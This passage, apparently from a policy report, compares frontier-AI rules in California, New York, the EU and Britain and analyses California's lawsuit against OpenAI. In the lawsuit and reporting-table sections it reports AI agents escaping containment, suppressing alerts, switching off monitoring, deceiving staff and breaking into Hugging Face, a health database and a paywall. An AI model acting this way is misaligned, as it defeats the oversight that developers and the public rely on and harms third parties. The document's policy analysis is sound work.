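California nearly enacted a stricter law in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener covering models that took more than $10^{26}$ operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have needed a written safety protocol, a way to shut the model down completely, and a yearly outside audit. The bill would have banned them from releasing a model, or using it for much beyond training and testing, if it posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. It would also have required them to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

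Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it targeted the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it didn't consider whether a model was being used in a risky setting. *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), from the technology industry association CCIA, summarises his concerns as being that the bill was too broad and not properly based on risk.

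Newsom convened a group of experts, and in July 2025 Wiener rewrote SB 53 to follow the group's advice to "trust, but verify", according to his press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. SB 53 kept the written safety policy, incident reports, whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster. It dropped the shutdown requirement, the mandatory audits and the ban on unreasonably risky releases. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to technology industry lobbying.

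SB 53 kept the earlier bill's threshold of $10^{26}$ operations, although Newsom had criticised that bill for judging models by their size. He may have minded the crude threshold less this time because the new law leaves the company to decide what counts as too dangerous.

### Assigning the job inside a company

The most direct attempt to settle who must act is in the EU Code. Companies that sign it agree to define four responsibilities for systemic risk, meaning the large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. The Code also describes an arrangement that the AI Office will presume to be good enough:

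| Responsibility | What it involves | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company manages risk | A committee of the board, or another independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and responding to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products, and managers under them |
| Support and monitoring | Assessing the risks and watching how the owners manage them | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products |
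| Assurance | Telling the board whether the arrangements are adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help where appropriate |

The people who own the risks control the engineers who can fix a problem, but they also have the strongest reason to launch on time, so the Code requires a different executive to monitor the risks. Thibault Sottiaux, who oversees both products and internal security at OpenAI, could therefore be an owner under the Code, but not the monitor as well.

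The arrangement would also have helped the OpenAI team that noticed the agents' message board in May 2026. The team would have known which research manager had to deal with the problem, and the risk officer's staff would have had a reason to ask about it. The Code also requires companies to give all these people enough staff, money, computing power and information.

The Code has no rule for cases where the head of research judges a risk acceptable and the risk officer disagrees. The company must not proceed with an unacceptable risk, but the Code gives the risk officer no veto and sets no deadline for the board committee to decide. A company could fill this gap in its framework, which must describe how it has divided the responsibilities. Since the AI Office receives the framework, officials can at least find out afterwards whose job it was to act. This is much of what Thompson wanted when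 he proposed naming overseers in advance.

New York also requires large developers to file a statement every two years naming three people who can answer the state's questions. These people don't need to have any authority over the model.

### One test result under three laws

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a large developer is using an unreleased model to write its own software. A test shows that the model could break into a power company's control systems without human help, though it has not attacked anyone so far.

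In California this is not a "critical safety incident". That term covers actual harm from a catastrophic risk, injuries or deaths caused by a stolen or uncontrolled model, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The developer therefore only has to follow its framework and include its assessment in the next quarterly summary to the state's Office of Emergency Services, perhaps three months later. New York's rules are nearly the same. Neither law lets officials order the developer to stop using the model.

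Under the EU Code, the developer must decide whether the risk is acceptable before it continues developing or using the model. If it isn't, the developer must add safeguards and reassess the model. It doesn't have to report the result to the AI Office until it puts the model on the market. The AI Act's duties also focus on models that companies offer in Europe, so it is unclear how far they apply to a model that a company never intends to release, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

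So none of the three requires the developer to tell a government that week. Faster reporting is required only if something worse happens. The table covers the case where staff discover and understand each event on 1 March.

| Event | California | New York | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test shows that the model could attack a power company | In a summary by about 1 June | In a summary by about 1 June | Reduce an unacceptable risk before continuing |
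| In ordinary work, the model deceives staff to escape monitoring, making a catastrophe materially likelier | By 16 March | By 4 March | No fixed deadline unless serious harm follows |
| The model hacks another company, with no injuries and limited damage | Probably no report | Probably no report | By 6 March, if the breach is serious |
| The model escapes control and causes a serious blackout that injures people | By 16 March, or 2 March if lives are in imminent danger | By 4 March, or 2 March if lives are in imminent danger | By 3 March |

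The Code covers hacking that the American laws mostly leave out, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, though those laws cover some deception that the Code does not. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not apply to the break-in and that Wiener called this a mistake. SB 1047 had a broader definition, which included a model acting in ways no user had asked for if this raised the risk of critical harm. OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack under that definition.

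European officials were no better informed. According to *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段* (Gao, 2026), Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post. The Code's deadline might not have changed that. Signatories have five days to report a serious cyberattack after learning that their model was involved, and OpenAI published its post one day after making that connection. The longer delay came before OpenAI made the connection, when the five days would not yet have started. New York's 72 hours start once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, which makes it harder to put off reporting until the developer is certain. Even so, a deadline does little if the people who have the facts don't recognise that they point to an incident.

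### Developers, deployers and the gap between them

SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act place duties on developers and almost none on the businesses that build on their models. The RAISE Act expressly preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. This defense is fair if a customer has removed a safeguard, but it gives a developer little reason to find out what its customers are doing.

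EU law divides responsibility among three parties. The developer of a general-purpose model must document it for the companies that build on it and, if the model is advanced enough, manage systemic risks. A company that turns the model into a product is the "provider" of that system. The organisation that uses the finished system is the "deployer", a narrower meaning than the term usually has.

Transparency rules in force since August 2026 give the makers of AI systems and the firms that use them separate duties, which each can carry out without the other. Gao explains that the maker of a chatbot must build in a notice telling people they are talking to an AI, while a shop that uses cameras to read customers' emotions must put up a sign.

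Responsibility is harder to divide when a fault passes from a model's developer through a software company to an employer. Suppose a software company builds a hiring tool on another company's model, and an employer uses it to reject applicants. The tool marks down people with career gaps because of something in the model's training. The developer may reply that this is not a systemic risk, the software company cannot see the training data, and the employer trusts the software company. The high-risk rules would require the software company and the employer to look for such problems, but these rules now start on 2 December 2027 for hiring tools and other stand-alone systems, and in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until then, applicants must rely mainly on older discrimination and data protection laws.

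The software company gained one new remedy in August, the right to complain to the AI Office if a model's developer gives it inadequate documentation. But national authorities will have to do most of the enforcement for high-risk systems, and Gao reports that by March 2026 only eight of the EU's 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would be the contact point, though the deadline was August 2025.

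### Protection for staff who speak up

California offers whistleblowers the most detailed protection. A frontier developer may not punish a "covered employee" for reporting a breach of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the report, and can make it to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, update the person who made the report every month, and share reports with directors and officers every quarter, which will make it harder for directors to claim they were not told.

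If a dispute goes to court, the employee must first show that their report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons even without the report. This demanding standard suits cases where only the employer knows why it fired someone.

But SB 53 covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer outside those roles who notices a danger has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The law also limits who can receive a protected report. The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives might have qualified if monitoring tests was part of their job and they feared a catastrophe,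 but SB 53 would not have protected them when they spoke to the New York Times. It also doesn't mention outside evaluators such as METR, so it offers little help to a researcher who loses a job for talking to one.

The EU Code lists protection from retaliation as one example of a healthy "risk culture", alongside staff surveys and messages from senior management. The lead drafters of its safety chapter warned that existing legal protection for whistleblowers was limited and recommended a dedicated channel to the AI Office. Gao reports that the Commission has since opened a confidential channel. The amended RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers, so staff in New York rely on the state's general employment law.

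### Too early, or too kind to large companies

Some critics think states should not write these laws at all. Frazier and Thierer, in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, argue that costly rules from a few Democratic states will hold back innovation across the country. A more moderate worry is that legislators know too little about AI to choose good rules, and that bad ones will be hard to remove.

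Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, call this the "evidence dilemma", which is close to Collingridge's dilemma. They defend SB 53 as a partial way out because it makes companies produce the evidence that later rules will need. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a think tank that is usually wary of regulation, also treats compulsory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Some of the Carnegie group have since joined Anthropic or the California agency that receives the reports, so they are not all disinterested. Their argument is still sound, because a useless report wastes some staff time, while a ban on the wrong kind of model could do much more harm.

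The EU has already had trouble with a rule that became outdated quickly. The Code's drafters assumed that the strictest duties would apply to between 5 and 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold of $10^{25}$ operations within a few years. The Commission can raise that threshold. In California, a state department must review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only legislators can change them.

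The complaint that such laws favour large firms applies only weakly to the American ones. A start-up with revenue below $500 million has no duty to write a framework, though if it trains a frontier model it must publish basic facts such as the model's release date and intended uses. Brookings, a think tank, argues that SB 53 levels the playing field because it mostly turns into law what major companies already claim to do. A company just above the threshold may be at a disadvantage because it has to create procedures that its larger rivals already have, but with half a billion dollars in revenue it can afford to write down how it tests its models.

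The low cost also suggests that the laws change little. If the leading companies were already doing most of what SB 53 requires, its main effects are to stop them from quietly abandoning those practices and to make other companies adopt them. Both are worthwhile, but they will not slow a race in which every company follows a lenient policy.

### Federal attempts to override the states

The federal government could still displace the state laws. It has actively opposed state rules for frontier AI, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. KPMG warned in August 2026 that officials might challenge state laws under a Trump executive order, or that Congress might override them by adopting the White House's legislative framework. An executive order alone cannot repeal a state law, so the government would need a court ruling or an act of Congress. SB 53 was still in force in November, when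 Ziosi and colleagues published their advice on implementing it.

California and New York can each let developers follow any federal rules on incident reporting instead of the state's own, if the federal rules are at least equivalent. New York would still require a copy of each report. California's SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency.

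The state laws may become national rules in practice. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* argues that many frontier developers will probably follow the strictest common standard everywhere instead of running a separate system for each state.

### Enforcement so far

The EU took its first formal step on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, when the AI Office sent information requests to developers of general-purpose models. Mätzler, whose firm represents such developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision had been very cooperative until then. The requests showed that the office now expected companies to have their documents ready. Developers of the most advanced models also received questions about systemic risk.

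The AI Office has much stronger powers. It can demand access to a model, order a company to reduce a risk and, according to Gao, have a model taken off the market. In July the Commission adopted procedures for evaluating models (Sorainen, 2026). But the office may not have enough staff to use these powers. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), while the Code's drafters had recommended 100 for the office's safety unit. New York will charge large developers for the cost of running its office, which may help it avoid the same shortage.

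California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack, after the harm had occurred. It is harder to judge how well SB 53 works before harm occurs, because companies' incident reports and summaries of internal risk are exempt from the state's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to start publishing anonymised totals until 1 January 2027. For the law's first year, the public could not tell how many warnings the state had received or what anyone did about them.

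## California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. SB 53 did not cover the break-in, so Bonta used two older laws that apply to any business in the state, one on public nuisances and one on unfair competition. If he wins, OpenAI will be *liable*, or legally required to answer for the harm, usually by paying money or obeying a court order. The prospect of being sued can also make a developer more careful beforehand.

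### The complaint

California Attorney General Bonta argues in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards on the models it releases but deliberately omits or removes them during training and experiments. He says the company then tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with exploitable flaws, and "ignored or missed" signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped.

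Removing the safeguards was not careless in itself, because OpenAI could not measure a model's hacking ability if the model refused to hack. But it left OpenAI relying on containment and monitoring, and staff had already seen agents bypass the containment.

Bonta also alleges that OpenAI misled its customers and the public. The company had assured them that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure, isolated environments, but Bonta says it broke its own internal policies. He cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

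The complaint also cites OpenAI's disclosure to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). The total makes it hard to describe the attack as a freak accident, but it does not show how many of the incidents were serious. In some serious cases, agents got into a foreign government's health database, and others gained administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI.

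State officials had struggled to find out more. In August, a coalition of attorneys general demanded information from OpenAI. In *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office said the company had "released" an experimental model, though OpenAI never meant to release it. Bonta served a subpoena at the end of September, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office. He complains that OpenAI has answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. A lawsuit gives him stronger tools, because each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath.

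### What the state must prove

California's Civil Code defines a nuisance broadly, as anything that harms health or interferes with people's comfortable enjoyment of life or property. A nuisance is public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at once, as a polluted river does. The state must generally show four things:

1. OpenAI created a harmful condition or helped to create it.
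2. The condition affects a considerable number of people at the same time.
3. The interference is substantial and unreasonable, so that its seriousness outweighs the usefulness of what OpenAI was doing.
4. OpenAI's conduct was a substantial factor in causing it.

The state does not have to prove how much any one person lost. In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies liable for a public nuisance because, decades earlier, they or their predecessors had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. The companies later settled for $305 million. That ruling helps Bonta, who also alleges that a company went ahead despite knowing about a hazard.

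But the lead paint was still on people's walls, whereas OpenAI has shut down the models behind the attack, and most internet users never noticed it. Bonta therefore argues that the nuisance is the way OpenAI tests models. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports his argument that this testing threatens anyone with a connected computer, as well as power grids, hospitals and banks. The court will have to decide whether a danger that millions of people share, but few have suffered from, interferes with their lives. The 80 incidents are relevant because they suggest that the danger is continuing.

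Judges outside California have resisted broadening public nuisance law. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, ruling that nuisance law did not extend to making and selling a legal product. That reasoning may not help OpenAI much, because the company was not selling the model that caused most of the damage.

The claim under the Unfair Competition Law looks stronger. An attorney general must show that a company's statements were likely to deceive people, but need not show that anyone lost money by believing them. OpenAI has acknowledged that its automated monitors did not cover the hacking tests. If it told the public that it watched such tests constantly, as Bonta alleges, it will have trouble defending that statement. The claim would be weaker if OpenAI had promised only to monitor its models in general.

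### What the state wants

Bonta asks the court to order OpenAI to end the nuisance, change its practices and pay civil penalties. Boone reports that he also asks for OpenAI to give up any profits from the risky conduct. Barmann reports that the suit seeks monetary damages too, but the complaint's title does not list them. Hugging Face would probably have to bring its own case to recover its losses.

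The penalties could be trivial or very large, because the Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 per violation and the court decides what counts as a violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh. The total was so high because the company had sent out so many misleading messages. Profits will be hard to calculate for a model that never went on sale.

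A court order would probably do more than the money to prevent another attack. If a judge ordered OpenAI to continue the monitoring it now requires of itself, the company would need the court's permission to stop. The order would not bind OpenAI's rivals, though, and the judge would have to write technical requirements for systems that change every few months.

### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He told Boone that since the break-in the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from their instructions. He also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. That claim is hard to reconcile with Bonta's account of the subpoenas.

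Other developers' models have also escaped control. Four days before Bonta sued, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same Unfair Competition Law. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund et al., 2026) lists incidents involving Anthropic's models as well as OpenAI's, including one in which a model got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote count data. Unlike Bonta, these private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property because of the unfair practice.

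Pointing to other offenders is a weak legal defence, and it may even hurt OpenAI. If every major laboratory knew that models could behave this way, Bonta will find it easier to argue that OpenAI should have foreseen the attack. The defence makes more sense as a complaint about fairness, since OpenAI published a great deal about its failure and a more secretive company might have escaped attention.

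No judge has yet ruled on the allegations. Defendants in California normally have 30 days after receiving a complaint to answer it or ask the court to dismiss it, so OpenAI need not respond before mid-December. On 22 November, Bonta repeated in his newsletter that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

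### When liability makes a company careful

A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes should take any precaution that costs less than the payments it would avoid. No official needs to tell it which precaution to take. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compared this approach with regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He identified four things that determine which works better:

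- *Knowledge*: liability works better when the company understands the risk better than officials do, since it can choose the precaution that suits it. Rules work better when officials know more.
- *Ability to pay*: liability gives too little incentive if the harm could exceed everything the company owns.
- *Chance of a suit*: it also gives too little if the company will probably escape, because the harm is spread thinly, appears years later or is hard to trace.
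- *Administrative cost*: liability is cheaper to run, because courts become involved only after harm, while regulators must supervise companies that never cause any.

Shavell concluded that neither liability nor regulation was enough alone and that a sensible system would usually combine them. His first condition, who knows more about the risk, favours liability for the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI knew far more about its tests than any official did. Officials may know more about other dangers, such as a foreign government's plans to steal a model. OpenAI could also afford to pay for the attack's limited damage. But the attack was traced to OpenAI largely because the company matched its own records to a break-in that Hugging Face had reported. If an agent does less conspicuous harm, the victim may not know whom to sue.

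The second and third problems fit into one formula. Let $p$ be the chance of a disaster, $L$ the harm it would do, $A$ the most the company can lose, and $s$ the chance that victims sue and win. Then

$$\text{expected harm} = pL, \qquad \text{company's expected loss} = p\,s\,\min(L, A)$$

Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, which makes the expected harm $10 billion. If the company can lose at most $1 trillion, its expected loss is only $1 billion, even if victims are certain to win. Society would gain from a $3 billion precaution that removes the risk, but the company would be spending $3 billion to avoid an expected loss of $1 billion. The company would break even on the precaution only if it could lose $3 trillion.

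The numbers are invented, and real executives care about more than money. But the gap widens as the possible harm grows, so liability protects least against the disasters that worry people most, and a large enough disaster might leave no court to hear the case.

### Proposals to strengthen liability

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed several remedies in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The table shows how they would apply to the same example if victims could prove carelessness half the time and insurers priced the risk correctly.

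| Arrangement | Company's expected loss | Buys the $3 billion precaution? |
|---|---|---|
| Victims must prove carelessness | $0.5 billion | No |
| Strict liability | $1 billion | No |
| Strict liability and $1 trillion of compulsory insurance | $2 billion | No |
| Strict liability and punitive damages for near misses | About $10 billion | Yes |

Under *strict liability*, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Weil argues that courts could treat the development of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, as they treat blasting with explosives. Victims would then not have to prove what a careful developer would have done, which is hard when nobody has settled on the right precautions. Companies could no longer defend themselves by pointing to equally careless rivals. One objection is that a developer would pay for all the harm while users and the public enjoyed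 much of the benefit, so it might hold back useful products. In the example, strict liability doubles the expected loss, but the company still cannot pay more than it has.

Weil's most unusual proposal addresses that limit through *punitive damages*, which are payments on top of compensation. He would have courts impose them when a company causes a modest harm through conduct that could have caused a catastrophe. Suppose the flaw in the example also has a 5% chance of causing a $10 million incident. Liability for the catastrophe leaves $9 billion of expected harm uncovered. To make the company bear that amount before a catastrophe happens, a court would charge it $9 billion divided by 5%, or $180 billion, for each small incident.

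That award would be 18,000 times the compensation. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages of more than nine times the compensation would rarely be constitutional. Courts also normally require malice or recklessness, and Weil would drop that requirement. The award would also depend heavily on the estimated chance of catastrophe. It could be $18 billion if the estimate was 0.01% and $1.8 trillion if it was 1%. If experts disagreed by that much, judges would be setting enormous penalties based on guesses. A smaller increase for near misses would be easier to defend, though it would close less of the gap.

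Compulsory insurance, which Trout also proposes, makes a company pay before anything goes wrong. An insurer can charge less for better precautions or refuse to cover a reckless test. But Anthropic told investors in November that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund et al. In the example, the company would need $2 trillion of cover for the $3 billion precaution to break even. Insurance is more promising for incidents like the July attack, provided that insurers can inspect the tests. If insurers charge every company the same, insurance could make companies less careful.

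PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Florida's June suit over ChatGPT includes claims of strict liability and public nuisance. The Florida Attorney General's Office also wants to hold Altman personally liable, whereas California's suit names two OpenAI organisations and up to 100 unidentified defendants, but not Altman. He could pay only a tiny part of a large loss, but an executive who might lose his own fortune has a reason to respond to warnings that he would not have if only shareholders' money were at risk.

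A rule requiring the $3 billion precaution would protect people from a catastrophe more directly than any of these proposals. But a regulator would first have to know that the precaution existed, and the company might be the only one able to explain it.

### Written warnings as evidence

Lawsuits may also affect whether staff write their concerns down, because a cautious lawyer who sees a company's words used against it might advise everyone there to write less. Bonta relies largely on OpenAI's own words to show that it knew about the danger. He notes that it has warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and he quotes a warning by current and former employees about losing control of AI. The nonprofits likewise quote Altman and Amodei on how badly AI could go.

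Staying silent about a risk can be legally risky too. Bonta accuses OpenAI of having ignored *or* missed the signs, so, much like Carro and Lagnado's participants, he would blame a company that failed to look for them as well as one that saw them and carried on. The Straits Times reports that British Columbia has sued OpenAI for allegedly failing to report a school shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT. That suit gives companies a reason to pass warnings on. A written risk assessment can also help a company in court if it shows that managers took the danger seriously and acted.

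Fear of lawsuits therefore probably discourages written warnings most at companies whose managers do not expect to act on them. Even at companies that do mean to act, lawyers can ask staff to send concerns only to them, because courts usually protect confidential legal advice. The engineers who could fix the problem may then never see the message.

California courts do not accept a later repair as proof that a defendant had been careless, because companies might otherwise put off repairs. The rule does not cover earlier warnings, and it should not cover them completely, or a company could ignore an emailed warning and then keep it out of court. As a compromise, the American aviation regulator has, since the 1970s, usually waived penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations through a confidential system. A judge in the OpenAI case could similarly set lower penalties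 for incidents that the company reported promptly than for any that it withheld from Bonta's subpoenas.

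## Britain's postponed AI bill

The British government is among the best informed in the world on frontier AI, but Britain has no law written for it. In 2023 it founded what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI). *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), describes AISI as the first state-backed body to focus on the safety of advanced AI. Labour won the 2024 election after promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". It made a similar commitment in the King's Speech that July, which set out the government's planned laws. As of December 2026, there is still no bill and no date for one.

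### Two years of reasons

In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told a Financial Times conference that he would legislate within the next year to make developers' voluntary testing agreements binding. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had postponed the bill while they tried to align with the new Trump administration, and were reluctant to make Britain less attractive to AI companies. In June it reported a further delay of at least a year, because Kyle now wanted a comprehensive bill that would also cover copyright.

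Ministers first delayed the bill in deference to another state and to companies that might invest elsewhere. They then put the matter off to a later, larger bill, which had a serious drawback even though it sounds more diligent. The original bill was short and would have made companies hand over their models for AISI to test. Ministers had now tied it to a bitter dispute between AI developers and the people whose work they train on.

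By October 2025 the government's position was that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. The minister, Baroness Lloyd, gave this answer when a peer asked whether AISI would get binding powers, as Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records. At least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI, but none is dedicated to it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*, a report on a parliamentary hearing in February 2026. This arrangement can work for a hiring tool, since equality and data protection law already apply to employers. It does little to stop a developer from testing a dangerous model carelessly before anyone uses it, because no sector regulator is responsible for that testing.

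Andy Burnham became prime minister in the summer of 2026. In July, Saran (2026) reported in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* that the new government had broken up the science and technology department, which had been responsible for the bill. The new minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, attends Cabinet. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked him whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In the same letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked what companies had to report about such incidents. When another committee asked about regulation that month, Narayan (2026) replied that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

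He was blunter at Labour's party conference, where he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because the country lacks the energy and data centres to build it and copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier language model there. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, quotes the lawyer John Buyers, who thought this overstated the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material in Britain risks a lawsuit from the copyright owners, which is different from a ban on training.

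Narayan also overlooks most of the danger, which comes from models built elsewhere and used in Britain. Breese describes how Getty Images sued Stability AI in London for copying its pictures to train an image generator, then dropped that claim because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

### What the institute can and cannot do

AISI tests models before and after release and advises ministers on its findings. But it "is not a regulator", according to *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. The MPs point out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to a new model, disclosure of incidents, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

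| Step | Can AISI do it? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Get a model before release | If the developer offers it | Developer |
| Test the model for dangerous abilities | Yes, within the access it has | AISI |
| Advise ministers and publish findings | Yes | AISI and ministers |
| Learn of an incident inside a company | If the company reports it | Developer |
| Make a company fix a fault or delay a release | No | Developer |

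Suppose AISI finds that a model due out on Friday can help a beginner break into a water company's systems, but the developer believes its filters will prevent this. AISI can explain its findings to the developer and warn ministers, and a minister can telephone the chief executive. If the chief executive still wants to release the model, no British official has a power designed to stop the release. AISI could publish a warning, but the developer might then not offer AISI its next model for testing.

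Voluntary testing has some advantages. A company may show its problems more freely to scientists who cannot fine it, and the business committee wants to protect the cooperation and specialist staff that AISI depends on. That is a good reason to give enforcement to another body, but a weaker reason to leave access voluntary, since the companies most likely to refuse are the ones AISI most needs to examine. Most of the developers that promised access at the Bletchley summit were reportedly slow to provide it.

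More money will not close this gap. The latest Budget put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. That may pay for better tests, but the government would still need the developer to permit them and agree to act on the results.

### What Parliament asked for

On 14 September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), it argued that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to the businesses that deploy their systems, though those businesses are often less powerful and less able to spot a risk. It wanted responsibility to rest with whoever is best able to prevent the harm. According to Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*,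 the committee's 20 recommendations include duties on developers to look for risks and a ban on systems that infer people's emotions.

The government replied on 20 November, six days late, and emphasised the continuing role of its existing specialist regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). But in Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), dated 1 December, campaigners complained that they had still received no reply.

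Other parliamentarians wanted different laws. Alex Sobel, who chairs the human rights committee, also proposed a ban on superintelligence. More than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support the ban, and the government said it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The business committee followed on 18 November by listing ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of any power to demand access to a model, require incident reports or halt a deployment.

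These demands overlap, but a bill that met all of them would cover police cameras, hiring tools, whistleblowers, open models and superintelligence. It would take years to write, and each part would give some group a reason to oppose the bill. Kyle's comprehensive bill had much the same problem. The 2024 promise was easier to keep because it concerned only a handful of companies.

### The Manchester Compact

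On 30 November Burnham gave evidence to the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of Commons committees, and read aloud parts of a letter he had received from AISI the day before. According to the official transcript, the Liaison Committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026), AISI believed, though it was "highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". AISI also wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations", as reported in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

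Burnham's response was to propose an international agreement, the Manchester Compact. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, in 2027, and he hopes its members will agree the compact at their summit that November. It has four guardrails, set out in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026):

1. *Control*: AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
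2. *Openness*: developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
3. *Independent checks*: outside experts can verify that developers are managing the risks. Burnham told the committee that these experts might be embedded in the companies.
4. *Public benefit*: developers build AI for purposes such as science and medicine, and keep it away from people who would misuse it.

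AISI is due to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham also created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and offered AISI's help to other countries and developers. When MPs asked about a British AI bill, he indicated that common international principles should come first, Business Quarter reports.

*UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* (Koopman, 2026) reports that the prime minister said in September that governments, not technology companies, must take the biggest decisions on AI. For now, though, he is asking the companies to be transparent and other governments to agree. Some of the companies are waiting for him to act. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) records the prime minister saying he had heard from people in the leading laboratories that "intervention is needed". Liam Byrne, the business committee's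 chair, asked him whether the companies would really accept the four principles, given that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence.

### The case for waiting

Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, and the business committee describes them as beyond Britain's jurisdiction. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. A British law could not have stopped OpenAI's agents from escaping during tests in the United States.

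But a country can regulate what foreign companies sell there. The European Union already applies its AI rules this way. New York has also legislated, though it is home to few frontier developers and has a smaller economy than Britain. It has somewhat more leverage than that comparison suggests, because a company would find it harder to withdraw from one American state than from Britain.

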